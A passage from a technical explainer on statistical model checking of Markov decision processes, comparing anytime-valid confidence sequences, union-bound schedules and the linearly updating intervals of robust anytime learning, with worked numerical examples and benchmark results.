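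The tool can update states at different times. A state's new lower bound is a worst-case average of its successors' lower bounds. If those bounds and the state-action pair's confidence set are correct, the new bound is correct too, even if the tool has not updated the rest of the model for a long time.

Upper bounds can get stuck when the system can move in circles. Suppose a robot can walk back and forth between two rooms forever, and the only way out leads to the goal with probability 0.3. Each room's upper bound starts at 1 and stays there, because the robot can always walk to the other room, whose bound is also 1. These bounds are valid, but they never tighten. Verification researchers call such a group of states an end component. Kueffner and colleagues merge each end component into a single state before sampling, while Ashok and colleagues lower the upper bounds of its states to the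 upper bound of the best exit.

### Pairs first or rounds first?

Ashok and colleagues divide δ in the opposite order, first among rounds of sampling and then among the transitions within each round. With a plain union bound, the order alone makes no difference. If there are m pairs and check i gets the fraction 1/h(i), each pair gets δ/(h(i)m) at that check either way. The methods differ because i counts rounds of sampling for the whole model in Ashok and colleagues' method and trials of one particular pair in the other.

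This matters most for actions that the tool rarely tries. Suppose a model has 100 state-action pairs with two successors each, δ is 0.05, and the tool has tried a certain action 50 times. If the action's share of δ halves each round, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.39 in round 10. If the tool takes until round 20 to collect the same 50 trials, the half-width is 0.47, because the share has kept shrinking while the tool sampled other actions. A stitched confidence sequence with an error budget of 0.0005 gives a half-width of about 0.35 in both cases.

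Dividing δ among pairs first also removes the need for rounds, so the tool can update its bounds after any step and use them to choose the next action. A tool that works in rounds may keep exploring an action until the round ends, even if the first few trials showed it to be poor.

### Why can the data guide the exploration?

The guarantee holds even though the tool uses earlier outcomes to choose where to go next, which might seem to bias the data. To see why, we can imagine that each state-action pair has an endless list of successors, written before the run begins, with each entry drawn independently from the pair's true distribution. Whenever the tool tries a pair, the system moves to the next state on that pair's list.

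This imaginary system behaves exactly like the real one, because in an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action. The tool's decisions affect how far it reads down each list, but not what is on the list. Each confidence sequence is correct at every position on its list with probability at least 1 − δ/m, so it is correct wherever the tool stops reading. By the union bound, all m sequences are correct throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

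The estimates themselves can still be biased, as they are with fixed-time intervals, but the confidence sequence is wide enough to allow for this.

The argument also covers data that someone else collected. Kueffner and colleagues note that the bounds remain correct with the stated probability even if nobody knows which policy produced a batch of data, although the bounds may be far apart if that policy took important actions too rarely. However, the analyst must include every trial. If an engineer deletes the runs in which the robot crashed, the remaining entries no longer come from the true distribution. The analyst must also know which actions are available in each state, because one overlooked action can completely change the highest reachable value.

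### One guarantee for every property and policy

A guarantee on the transition probabilities covers every property at once. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore distinguish learning a model, which does not depend on the objective, from bounding one property.

With fixed-time intervals, an analyst could safely check extra properties only if earlier results did not affect when data collection stopped. Confidence sequences remove that restriction, so the analyst can choose which properties to check after looking at the data. For example, a team verifying that a robot reaches its charging station might notice that it often passes close to a staircase. The team could then compute the probability that the robot falls, without using any more of δ.

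The same applies to policies. A model with 20 states and four actions in each has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to assign one action to each state. If an analyst estimates the value of each policy and picks the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high by chance. Testing each policy separately would require dividing δ by a trillion and using separate data for each one. But the model has only 80 state-action pairs, so dividing δ by 80 is enough to obtain a valid lower bound for every policy, including the one that looks best.

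Some ways of saving data give up this generality. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that a tool can allocate less of δ, or none, to pairs that do not matter for the property being checked. The resulting guarantee does not automatically extend to a property for which those pairs matter. An e-process that tests one property directly has the same limitation. A model also cannot be used to check properties that depend on quantities it leaves out. If the analyst also has to estimate the energy that each action uses, for example, those estimates need their own intervals and their own share of δ.

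### Successors that have not appeared yet

The method described so far requires a list of each action's possible successors. Without that list, the tool must use part of δ to establish that every successor has been observed. This is possible if the analyst knows p_min, a lower bound on the probability of any existing transition.

An action then has at most 1/p_min successors, and the chance of missing any particular one in n trials is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. The chance of missing at least one is therefore at most

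(1/p_min) × (1 − p_min)ⁿ.

Suppose p_min is 0.01 and a pair has an error budget of 0.0005, half of which the tool reserves for this purpose. The formula falls below 0.00025 after 1,284 trials. From then on, the tool can treat the successors it has seen as the complete list and use the other half of the budget for the confidence sequence. Before then, it can still compute valid bounds by assuming that any probability not accounted for leads to a state with value 0 for the lower bound or 1 for the upper bound.

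Kueffner and colleagues suggest a different check, which adds up the lower confidence bounds of all the successors seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another successor. This works well for an action that always leads to the same state, where it takes about 1,560 trials with the Beta test and the same budget. But if an action leads to two states equally often, the sum falls short of 1 by the sum of the two intervals' half-widths. With stitched intervals, it takes roughly 310,000 trials to bring this shortfall below 0.01, so the simpler check needs far fewer trials in this case.

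Both checks depend on p_min being correct. If an action's failure occurs on average once in 10,000 trials, it has an 88 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 1,284. If it doesn't appear and the analyst has set p_min to 0.01, the tool would wrongly rule it out.

A known p_min is the more realistic assumption for some systems, and a known list of successors is for others. Ashok and colleagues regard p_min as a light assumption in many cases. For example, chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates. Kueffner and colleagues cite the opposite case of a system with uncertain error rates. Engineers may know every way such a system can fail but not the probability of the least likely failure.

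### Why some knowledge is necessary

Without either kind of knowledge, no finite sample is enough for reachability over an unlimited time. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin tossed until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any positive probability on each toss, and 0 if heads is impossible.

If a tool could always give a precise answer after finitely many tosses, then for a coin that cannot land heads, it would have to stop after some number N of tails and report a value near 0. For a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(2N), the first N tosses are all tails with probability at least 1/2. The tool would then report the same answer, although the true value is 1. It would therefore be wrong at least half the time on this coin, whatever δ the analyst chose.

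A deadline removes the difficulty, because a tiny probability can become a certainty only over an unlimited number of attempts. If none of 30,000 tosses lands heads, a fixed-time interval with δ = 0.05 limits the probability of heads to about 0.0001, so the probability of at least one head in the next 100 tosses is at most about 1 per cent.

### States that the tool discovers later

The tool can divide δ equally among all pairs only if it knows how many there are. If it discovers states as it explores, it has to reserve some of δ for states it hasn't found yet. Kueffner and colleagues suggest giving δ/2 to the first 1,000 states, δ/4 to the next 1,000, and so on. The order in which the tool finds states depends on the data, but the guarantee still holds because the tool fixes each state's share on finding it, before trying any action there.

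Halving the shares from one block of states to the next means that a large model needs many more trials, as a long series of checks did. The largest model in Kueffner and colleagues' experiments has 345,120 states. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 1/share would reach about 250 for the last states, compared with about 22 if the shares of successive blocks fell as 1/j². A Hoeffding interval of a given width would therefore need about 11 times as many trials for those states. In practice, guided sampling may never visit most of the states.

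### How many samples does the new algorithm save?

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard verification models, running each method ten times on each model with a limit of 120 seconds per run. They report 320 combinations of model and method, although their detailed results list 15 models, which makes 300. For each model, they divided the average number of samples each method needed by the best method's average. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a score of 1 means it was the best on every model.

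The value test, which examines all of an action's successors together, has the best score, 1.3. The corrected implementation of Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method has the worst, 50. Six combinations of interval and schedule appear in both algorithms, so the algorithms can be compared directly.

| Interval and shares | Pairs first | Rounds first |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, halving | 1.6 | 19 |
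| Clopper–Pearson, 1/i² | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding, halving | 2.7 | 22 |
| Hoeffding, 1/i² | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Bernstein, halving | 4.1 | 23 |
| Bernstein, 1/i² | 5.0 | 8.6 |

The other methods all divide δ among pairs first. The Beta test and its plain-average version both score 1.5, the betting and stitched Bernstein sequences 1.8 and 2.0, and the stitched Hoeffding sequence 2.2. The betting Hoeffding sequence scores 11, so confidence sequences are not always efficient.

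Kueffner and colleagues summarize their result as 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That figure compares the 2019 method with the best method for each model, and no single method was best on all of them. The average ratio between two specific methods is one score divided by the other, which for the 2019 method and the value test is 50/1.3, or about 38.

Much of this factor has nothing to do with better intervals. The 2019 method works in much longer rounds than the other methods and also explores differently. The score falls in four steps:

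- **From 50 to 22**, a factor of 2.3, with shorter rounds and the newer exploration strategy but still Hoeffding intervals and halving shares.
- **From 22 to 6.8**, a factor of 3.2, with 1/i² shares and rounds that grow more slowly.
- **From 6.8 to 3.3**, a factor of 2.1, with δ divided among pairs first and updates after every step.
- **From 3.3 to 1.3**, a factor of 2.5, with the value test in place of Hoeffding intervals.

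The last step is the only one that changes just the statistics. Within the new algorithm, replacing a union bound over all trials with a confidence sequence of the same family saves a factor of 1.5 for Hoeffding (from 3.3 to 2.2) and 2.5 for Bernstein (from 5.0 to 2.0). These savings are useful but far smaller than a factor of 50. However, the third step requires intervals that are valid after every trial, so anytime-valid statistics contribute to its savings too.

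Timeouts make the averages less certain. Kueffner and colleagues count a timeout as twice the number of samples used by the worst method on that model. The 2019 method timed out on at least four models. On one of them, consensus-mec, they count it as using about 188 million samples, twice the 94 million another method took to finish, but the number it would have needed is unknown. The value test timed out on one model, random-grid, and without that model its score would be 1.1.

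The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives the number of samples, in thousands, for six of them. Both Hoeffding columns use 1/i² shares.

| Model | 2019 method | Hoeffding, rounds first | Hoeffding, pairs first | Value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| csma | 390 | 52 | 74 | 21 |
| manymecs | 1,941 | 655 | 1,056 | 401 |
| firewire_dl | timeout | 359 | 452 | 139 |
| evade-mdp | 10,007 | 3,789 | 1,322 | 317 |
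| consensus-mec | timeout | 82,413 | 960 | 479 |
| random-grid | timeout | timeout | 275 | timeout |

With Hoeffding intervals, dividing δ among pairs first reduces the number of samples by a factor of 86 on consensus-mec but increases it on the first three models. The increase is probably because the new algorithm reserves part of δ for a check after every trial. With 1,000 intervals and δ = 0.1, the logarithm in the Hoeffding width is about 29 after 10,000 trials of an action. For the round-based tool, it is about 14 after 14,000 simulated paths, because the tool has completed only seven rounds. The new algorithm then needs about twice as many trials for the same width, so it uses fewer samples overall only if better exploration offsets the extra trials.

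The value test avoids most of this overhead. It needed the fewest samples of the four methods on the five models in the table where it finished. On a model called pacman, however, it took about 47,000 samples, while the round-based Clopper–Pearson method with 1/i² shares took about 34,000.

The study measures efficiency under fairly favourable conditions. The tools were given the possible successors of every action, so the results leave out the effort of finding them. Kueffner and colleagues chose the precision for each model arbitrarily, and in some cases it was very loose. For wlan_dl.0, a model with 189,703 states, ε was 0.9, which excludes very little when the answer is a probability. The time limit also puts methods that need few samples but a lot of computation at a disadvantage. Kueffner and colleagues consider this a minor concern, since every method handled thousands of updates per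 second and real systems usually take much longer to produce a sample. If samples can be produced extremely quickly, they recommend the betting Bernstein sequence, which is easier to compute.

No independent replication of these results appears to have been published by early October 2026. Kueffner and colleagues checked their Java code against a separate Python implementation on random problems, and tested statistically whether each method's intervals were correct as often as guaranteed. They also gave the 2019 method the improvements that Meggendorfer and colleagues had developed for fixed data sets, which makes the comparison fairer.

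## How much wider are intervals that hold at all times?

After 400 successes in 1,000 trials, an interval that holds at every sample size can be as narrow as one that holds only at 1,000, or almost three times as wide. The width depends on the method and on how well the analyst guessed the sample size in advance.

The half-width of a fixed-time interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an interval w times as wide needs about w² times as many trials to reach the same precision. The table gives this sample ratio for δ = 0.05 and an observed frequency of 0.4. It compares each Hoeffding-type interval with the fixed-time Hoeffding interval, and each binomial interval with the fixed-time Clopper–Pearson interval.

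| Method | Half-width, 1,000 trials | Sample ratio | Half-width, 1,000,000 trials | Sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed time | 0.043 | 1 | 0.0014 | 1 |
| Hoeffding, ten planned checks | 0.055 | 1.6 | 0.0017 | 1.6 |
| Hoeffding, doubling checks, 1/i² shares | 0.066 | 2.4 | 0.0022 | 2.8 |
| Hoeffding, every trial, 1/n² shares | 0.095 | 4.9 | 0.0040 | 8.6 |
| Stitched sequence | 0.065 | 2.3 | 0.0022 | 2.6 |
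| Normal mixture tuned for 1,000 | 0.048 | 1.2 | 0.0019 | 2.0 |
| Single line tuned for 1,000 | 0.043 | 1.0 | 0.0215 | 250 |
| Clopper–Pearson, fixed time | 0.031 | 1 | 0.00096 | 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson, ten planned checks | 0.044 | 2.0 | 0.0014 | 2.1 |
| Clopper–Pearson, every trial, 1/n² shares | 0.086 | 7.7 | 0.0037 | 15 |
| Beta test, uniform prior | 0.055 | 3.1 | 0.0022 | 5.0 |

The doubling checks happen at powers of two, so their figures are for 1,024 and 1,048,576 trials. At trial 1,000, the latest interval is from trial 512 and has a half-width of 0.092.

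Comparing intervals across the two families can mislead. The Beta test looks only slightly worse than the fixed-time Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 0.055 against 0.043, mainly because the Hoeffding interval is itself loose. The Beta test needs about three times as many trials as Clopper–Pearson to reach the same width. Squaring the ratio of their widths slightly underestimates this difference, because the Beta test's overhead grows as the run continues. It needs about 3,500 trials to reach a half-width of 0.031, rather than the 3,100 that squaring predicts.

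A team that already uses Hoeffding intervals with ten planned checks could switch to the Beta test and check after every trial without losing precision, and it would gain precision for rare events. After 10 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper end of the interval is 0.053 with a fixed-time Hoeffding interval, 0.028 with the Beta test and 0.018 with Clopper–Pearson. The family of intervals can therefore affect the width more than whether the guarantee holds at one sample size or at all of them.

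The ratios are also smaller in a model with many transitions. *Asymptotic Time-Uniform Inference for Parameters in Averaged Stochastic Approximation* (2024) applies the stitched boundary to d parameters at once, and d appears only inside the logarithm, next to the error budget. The same is true of fixed-time intervals, so a smaller budget per interval widens both kinds and makes the extra term for repeated checking matter less. With 100 intervals and a budget of 0.0005 each, the sample ratio after 1,000 trials falls from 2.3 to 1.6 for the stitched sequence and from 3.1 to about 1.8 for the Beta test.

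### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

The law of the iterated logarithm implies that any interval centred on k/n that holds at all times must eventually be wider than a fixed-time interval by a factor of order √(log log n). After a thousand trials, the law's envelope is still only roughly 2.0 standard errors, about as wide as a fixed-time 95 per cent interval.

This argument leaves open whether a cleverer estimate than k/n could avoid the extra factor. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, rule this out for a wide range of problems. They credit Roger Farrell with proving it in 1964 for a family of models that includes coin tosses, by an argument that depends on the special form of those models. Their own proof turns estimation into an endless series of tests:

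1. They choose a family of possible true values, one for each endless string of 0s and 1s. Each digit shifts the value by a third as much as the digit before it.
2. An estimate that is accurate enough reveals the first digit, then the second, and so on. Two values that first differ at digit k are three times as close as two that first differ at digit k − 1, so telling them apart takes about nine times as much data.
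3. If every digit had the same chance of being misread, an error would be certain sooner or later. To keep the total error probability below δ, the evidence for digit k must grow roughly in proportion to log k.
4. The sample size grows ninefold with each digit, so k is proportional to log n, and log k is roughly log log n.

For a transition whose probability may lie anywhere near 1/2, the result is that the half-width must be at least about

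¼ √((1 − δ) log log n / n)

at infinitely many sample sizes. Duchi and Haque also prove a bound that holds at every n. For this transition it is about ½ √(log(1/(4δ))/(2n)), or 0.014 after 1,000 trials with δ = 0.05.

These bounds settle the rate, but they are little help in estimating the overhead at ordinary sample sizes. The first formula gives only 0.011 at 1,000 trials, and it would not exceed the fixed-time Hoeffding half-width until log log n passed 31. Most of the difference between the methods in the table comes from constants and from how each method spreads δ over time. For example, Howard and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in their stitched boundary to using a sloping line in each epoch instead of the flat line used in some earlier constructions.

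A verifier also cannot avoid the factor by directly estimating a quantity that depends on several transitions. Duchi and Haque extend their bound to smooth functions of several unknown parameters, provided the samples are independent.

### Tuning for an expected sample size

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains why no boundary is best at every sample size. A confidence sequence has one fixed limit on its probability of ever making an error, early or late, so a boundary that is tighter at large sample sizes must be looser at small ones.

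Tuning the normal mixture for a million trials instead of 1,000 lowers its sample ratio after a million trials from 2.0 to 1.2, but the half-width after 1,000 trials is then 0.43, which makes the interval almost useless at that point.

An engineer can tune the Beta test through its prior. If the engineer expects a success probability of about 0.4 and gives this guess the weight of 100 earlier trials, the half-width after 400 successes in 1,000 trials is about 0.045 instead of 0.055. If the engineer had expected 0.2 with the same weight, it would be about 0.078. The interval is valid in both cases. Kueffner and colleagues used a uniform prior in their experiments to avoid fitting the method to their test problems, but suggest that domain knowledge could improve its performance.

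*Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs a sequence for analysts who can name only a range of likely sample sizes. The sequence stays close to a fixed-time Chernoff bound throughout that range and remains valid outside it. (The Chernoff bound is similar to Hoeffding's but accounts for the variance of the outcomes.) The construction also allows several separate ranges.

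### An experiment on single distributions

A verifier ultimately needs bounds on an action's average value, so Kueffner and colleagues compared the methods on that task before testing them on whole models. They used distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors, in four shapes. In the uniform shape, all successors are about equally likely. In the linear and squared shapes, the i-th successor's probability is proportional to i or i². In the last shape, one successor has about half the probability and the others share the rest. They also randomly varied each probability by up to 10 per cent.

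For each class, they generated 20 distributions and 40 random assignments of values to the successors. They drew 100,000 samples from each distribution, ran every method on them with a total error probability of 0.1, and recorded the gap between the lowest and highest average value that the method allowed. As a benchmark, they used Clopper–Pearson intervals that allocate the entire error probability to a single sample size.

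The value test was always among the best methods, and at 100,000 samples it was the most precise in almost all classes. The stitched and betting Bernstein sequences also did well across all shapes, but the methods based on Hoeffding's inequality were too conservative. Methods with doubling gaps between checkpoints often gave good intervals at the checkpoints, but their precision did not improve in between.

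The comparison measures precision in simulation. Kueffner and colleagues report that their Clopper–Pearson code had numerical problems with large samples and very small error budgets, and that their value test was sometimes numerically unstable. They rounded conservatively to keep the intervals correct, which may have made some slightly wider than necessary.

### How can the value test beat a fixed-time interval?

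The value test was sometimes more precise than the Clopper–Pearson benchmark, even though the benchmark had to be correct at only one sample size. The benchmark combines separate intervals for the successors, which loses more precision when there are many successors.

Suppose an action has 50 successors, half with value 0 and half with value 1, and each occurs 20 times in 1,000 trials. The observed average value is 0.5. With δ = 0.05, the two methods work as follows:

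- **Separate Clopper–Pearson intervals.** Each successor gets an error budget of 0.001, and its interval runs from about 0.0085 to 0.039. The worst case gives all 25 successors with value 1 their lowest probability at the same time, so the average value could be as low as 0.21. By symmetry, it could be as high as 0.79.
- **Value test with a uniform prior.** The test rejects distributions that fit the 50 counts badly as a whole. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all 25 successors with value 1 had occurred more than twice as often as expected, so the test rules this out. The average value must lie between 0.31 and 0.69.

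The value test's advantage over separate intervals shrinks as the data grow, because the wealth it loses while estimating 50 probabilities increases with log n. After 100,000 trials in the same proportions, the half-widths are about 0.031 for the value test and 0.036 for the separate intervals. With only two successors, one interval determines both probabilities, and the fixed-time interval is clearly narrower.

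Both methods give wide intervals in this example because their bounds must be correct for every assignment of values. An analyst who knew the values before seeing the data would only need to count how often the action led to a successor with value 1. A single Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of that outcome has a half-width of only 0.031 after 1,000 trials. In an MDP, however, the values depend on what the tool learns about the rest of the model.

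### Giving up validity after a planned end

Few projects can collect data indefinitely, so an analyst might prefer a guarantee that covers only the sample sizes the project can reach. In the extreme case, the final interval need be no wider than one calculated only at the end. Suppose a team plans to stop by trial 1,000 and wants a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval at that point. Before then, the team can exclude a candidate probability only if the final interval is certain to exclude it, whatever happens in the remaining trials. Every interim interval then contains the final one, so the chance that any of the intervals misses the true probability is still at most 5 per cent.

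The final half-width is 0.031, but the interim intervals are wide. After 360 successes in 900 trials, the remaining 100 trials could bring the final count to anything from 360 to 460, so the interval still runs from about 0.33 to 0.49. The team is allowed to stop early, but the interim intervals will seldom be narrow enough to give it a reason to.

An interval that holds only for a limited number of trials is also not necessarily narrower than one that holds at all times. *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications* (2013) gives a bound for the first n trials in which checking after every trial multiplies the bound on the failure probability by a factor of order log n, instead of n as in a plain union bound. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives a half-width of about 0.065 in the running example, compared with 0.071 for the union bound. The Beta test gives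 0.055, and its interval holds at all times.

### Starting later

An analyst who will certainly not stop in the first few hundred trials can get modestly narrower intervals by starting the guarantee later, so that no error probability is allocated to the earlier sample sizes. In the running example, the stitched half-width after 1,000 trials falls from 0.065 to 0.060 if the guarantee starts at trial 100, and to 0.055 if it starts at trial 500. These intervals are still exactly valid from the starting point onwards.

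### Relying on the normal approximation

An asymptotic confidence sequence also starts late, but its guarantee is only approximate. It treats the average as normally distributed and uses the observed variance. The chance that all intervals from trial m onwards are correct approaches 1 − δ as m grows, but there is no guarantee for any particular m. Near p = 1/2, the method gains little over an exact one because the variance bound of 1/4 is already close to the true variance. In the running example, the half-width of the tuned normal mixture falls only from 0.048 to 0.047.

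Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, combine this approximation with a late start and a planned end. The analyst chooses a first sample size m and a ratio Δ, and the intervals hold, approximately, at every sample size from m to Δm. In the simplest version, the interval is

k/n ± c s/√n,

where s is the observed standard deviation and c depends only on δ and Δ. With Δ = 1 there is a single check, and c is the usual 1.96. For a window from 100 to 1,000 trials, c is about 2.84, which gives a half-width of 0.044 at the end of the running example.

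A second version assigns most of the error budget to the end of the window. After 1,000 trials its half-width is about 0.035, which is 14 per cent wider than the usual normal interval. But after 100 trials its half-width is about 0.35, compared with 0.14 for the simplest version.

The two versions are continuous forms of designs that medical statisticians have used since the 1970s for a small number of planned checks. Finding the constant for such a design takes a separate numerical integral for each check, and Mathis and Waudby-Smith note that a popular software package allows at most 30 checks. Their constants need at most one integral, however many checks there are. In their simulations, confidence horizons needed fewer observations on average to reject a false hypothesis, but designs with a few planned checks were slightly more likely to reject it at all.

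They also simulated uniformly distributed data with windows starting at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 observations. The horizons were narrower than both exact and asymptotic confidence sequences, and their coverage was close to the stated level. In a simulated experiment with six treatments, the horizons separated the best two after about 800 observations, whereas asymptotic confidence sequences had not done so when the window ended at 1,500.

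These results may not carry over to rare transitions. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found the approximation adequate from about 100 observations even for a skewed continuous distribution, but it can be much worse for a 0/1 outcome. If a failure has probability 0.01, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 100 trials. The observed variance is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and excludes the true probability.

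The approximation's inaccuracy matters more when the error budget is divided among many intervals. Raising one interval's error probability by 0.001 hardly matters when its budget is 0.05. But if a model has 100 intervals, each with a budget of 0.0005, the same increase in each could add up to 0.1, twice the total budget.

A verifier would also have to define a separate window for each action, based on that action's trial count. An action with fewer than m trials would have no useful interval, and one that reached Δm trials would keep its last interval but could not narrow it. Confidence horizons are therefore better suited to monitoring a few common outcomes over a known period than to certifying a whole model with a strict δ.

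## What does robust anytime learning guarantee, and what if the system changes?

The robust anytime learning method of Suilen and colleagues is an anytime algorithm, so an analyst can stop learning at any moment and have a usable policy. The answer from such an algorithm usually improves with more time. Anytime validity is a different property, which limits the probability that the answer is wrong, no matter when the analyst stops.

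The main version of the method is an anytime algorithm, but its intervals are not anytime-valid. They would not reach the usual confidence levels even at a single sample size chosen in advance.

### An answer at any moment

The analyst knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities. By default, each unknown probability starts with the interval [0.0001, 0.9999]. The tool computes a robust policy and its worst-case performance on this interval MDP. If the performance is not good enough, the tool explores until its count for some state-action pair or transition has doubled, then updates the intervals and computes a new policy.

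A robust policy exists only if the intervals allow at least one probability distribution for each action, so Suilen and colleagues prove that every update preserves this property. An update replaces each bound with a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency. Because the frequencies add up to 1, upper bounds that added up to at least 1 before the update still do afterwards, and lower bounds that added up to at most 1 still do.

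Whenever the analyst stops, the tool has a policy that is optimal for the worst model within the intervals. The proof does not show that the true system is one of these models.

The tool can also use Hoeffding intervals. The June 2023 version corrects the faulty formula in the 2022 text and divides the error budget among the transitions whose probability is neither 0 nor 1. These changes repair the guarantee for a single planned check but not for a loop that reuses the whole budget in every round, which is the objection Kueffner and colleagues raise.

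### The Bayesian update rule

The method's main intervals are linearly updating intervals (LUI), which Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin introduced in 2009. Each transition has an interval [L, U] and two prior strengths, n_low and n_high, which express how many earlier trials the interval is worth. After N new trials of an action, k of which led to s′, the new bounds are

L′ = (nL + k)/(n + N) and U′ = (nU + k)/(n + N).

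The strength n is normally n_high. If the new data contradict the old intervals, which Suilen and colleagues call a prior-data conflict, n is n_low, so the new data count for more. The rule checks for conflicts separately at each end:

- The lower bounds use n_low if any successor's observed frequency is below its lower bound.
- The upper bounds use n_low if any successor's observed frequency is above its upper bound.

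The tool then adds N to both strengths.

Suppose an action succeeds 400 times in 1,000 trials. The prior interval is [0.0001, 0.9999] and the strengths are 5 and 10, the default values in the experiments. The observed frequency of 0.4 lies inside the prior interval, so n is 10. The new lower bound is (10 × 0.0001 + 400)/1010, or about 0.396, and the upper bound is (10 × 0.9999 + 400)/1010, or about 0.406.

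This interval is about 0.01 wide. With δ = 0.05, the fixed-time Hoeffding interval for the same data is almost nine times as wide, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is about six times as wide.

LUI intervals are narrow because their width shows how much the estimate depends on the prior and does not account for chance in the 1,000 real trials. A Bayesian prior of strength 10 acts like 10 imaginary trials run before the real ones. The LUI interval contains every estimate the analyst could reach by changing the outcomes of these imaginary trials.

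### How often does the interval contain the true probability?

Suppose the true probability is 0.4 and all the data arrive in one batch. The last column of the table comes from applying the update rule, not from an experiment.

| Trials | Width of LUI interval | Width of Hoeffding interval, δ = 0.05 | Standard error of k/n | Chance that LUI interval contains 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.272 | 0.049 | 63% |
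| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.086 | 0.015 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.027 | 0.0049 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000010 | 0.0027 | 0.00049 | 0.7% |

At each of these sample sizes, the interval contains 0.4 only if the number of successes is between five below and three above its expected value, which leaves nine possible counts however many trials there are. The typical deviation from the expected count grows from about 5 after 100 trials to about 15 after 1,000 and 490 after a million. The interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the error of the estimate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

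LUI thus gets its narrow intervals by giving up coverage. The table assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so optional stopping is not the cause. Splitting the data into several batches does not help either, because for an action with two outcomes and the default prior, the interval after n trials is never wider than 10/(n + 10).

### Convergence and self-correction

Suilen and colleagues claim that each interval converges to the true probability if the system does not change. They also claim that if an interval misses the true probability, the method will correct itself later. Neither claim conflicts with the table.

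Both ends of the interval approach the observed frequency, which approaches the true probability. The interval can therefore exclude the true probability almost all the time, even as the error shrinks to zero. If the tool pools all its data, a wrong interval will always eventually become correct again, because the number of successes returns close to its expected value infinitely often, with probability one. But the interval also becomes wrong again, and the proportion of time for which it is correct tends to zero.

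A prior-data conflict may not improve the interval either. Suppose the action in the example succeeds 420 times in a second batch of 1,000 trials, which is not unusual if the true probability is 0.4. The frequency of 0.42 is above the old upper bound of 0.406, so there is a conflict. The strengths are now 1,005 and 1,010, and the new interval runs from about 0.408 to 0.413. It is half as wide as the old interval but excludes 0.4, which the old one contained.

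Such conflicts are routine, even in a system that never changes. With two batches of 1,000 trials and a true probability of 0.4, the second frequency falls outside the first interval about 82 per cent of the time. An analyst should not treat a conflict as a sign that the system has changed.

Suilen and colleagues point out that a conflict can also widen an interval. This requires two strengths that are far apart and a conflict at only one end. Suppose one of an action's three successors has the interval [0.2, 0.3] with strengths 10 and 1,000, and occurs 60 times in 100 new trials. The upper bound rises to 0.57 because it uses the strength of 10. If every successor's frequency is above its lower bound, this interval's lower bound uses the strength of 1,000 and rises only to 0.24. The interval is now more than three times as wide, which is a sensible response to contradictory data. But the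 default strengths always differ by only 5, which is too little to widen the interval in practice.

### Why do the policies look safe in experiments?

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, state that an interval MDP learned with LUI is not guaranteed to include the true MDP. They add that in experiments LUI has been tighter than other methods while remaining sound. David Parker also co-authored the original LUI paper.

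Both statements might be true when the worst case is calculated over many transitions. Suppose a robot has 100 different tasks, each of which succeeds with probability 0.4, and an analyst wants a lower bound on the expected number of successes, which is 40. The analyst tries each task 1,000 times and adds up the lower ends of the 100 LUI intervals. Although each interval contains 0.4 only 23 per cent of the time, the total is a correct lower bound about 99.5 per cent of the time. This is because chance errors in the 100 estimates partly cancel out, while the worst case puts every probability at its lower end at once.

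This protection depends on the model and the amount of data. The bound is correct about 59 per cent of the time with one task and about 79 per cent with ten. With 100 tasks and 100,000 trials of each, it is correct only about 60 per cent of the time. A larger sample thus makes the bound less reliable, because the intervals shrink faster than the errors.

Suilen and colleagues tested LUI on six problems:

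| Problem | Task |
|---|---|
| Chain | Reach the end of 30 states in as few steps as possible, when a failed step leads back to the start |
| Aircraft | Pass another aircraft without colliding |
| Grid | Cross a slippery 10 × 10 grid without falling into a trap |
| Bandit | Find the best of 99 actions, with success probabilities 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 |
| Betting game, favourable | Maximize winnings over six bets, each with a win probability of 0.8 |
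| Betting game, unfavourable | The same, with a win probability of 0.2 |

The experiments compared LUI with Hoeffding intervals, maximum a-posteriori (MAP) estimates and a version of UCRL2 modified to output robust policies. A MAP estimate is the single most probable value given a prior and the data, so it has no interval around it. Each experiment was repeated 100 times.

LUI was the first method to find an optimal policy on every problem, although Hoeffding intervals performed about equally well on Chain and Grid. UCRL2 was the slowest. On Chain, both LUI and the Hoeffding version chose wrong actions after about five simulated paths, probably because of a bad early estimate, but recovered within about 100 paths. UCRL2 made a similar mistake after about 1,000 paths and took about 100,000 to recover. In the unfavourable betting game, only the MAP estimates led to a worse policy than necessary,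 and they needed almost 10,000 paths to recover.

The experiments also measured the estimation error, which is the policy's worst-case performance on the learned model minus its performance in the true system. If the aim is to maximize performance, a positive error means that the worst-case estimate was too high. MAP estimates were particularly prone to positive errors. The three interval methods were generally conservative, but Suilen and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions.

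This is good evidence that LUI finds effective policies with little data, but weaker evidence that its worst-case bounds are valid. The average estimation error over 100 repetitions can be negative even if the lower bound is too high in many individual runs. In the example of a single action with probability 0.4 and 1,000 trials, the lower bound averages 0.396, so the average estimation error is about −0.004, but the bound is above 0.4 in about 41 per cent of runs.

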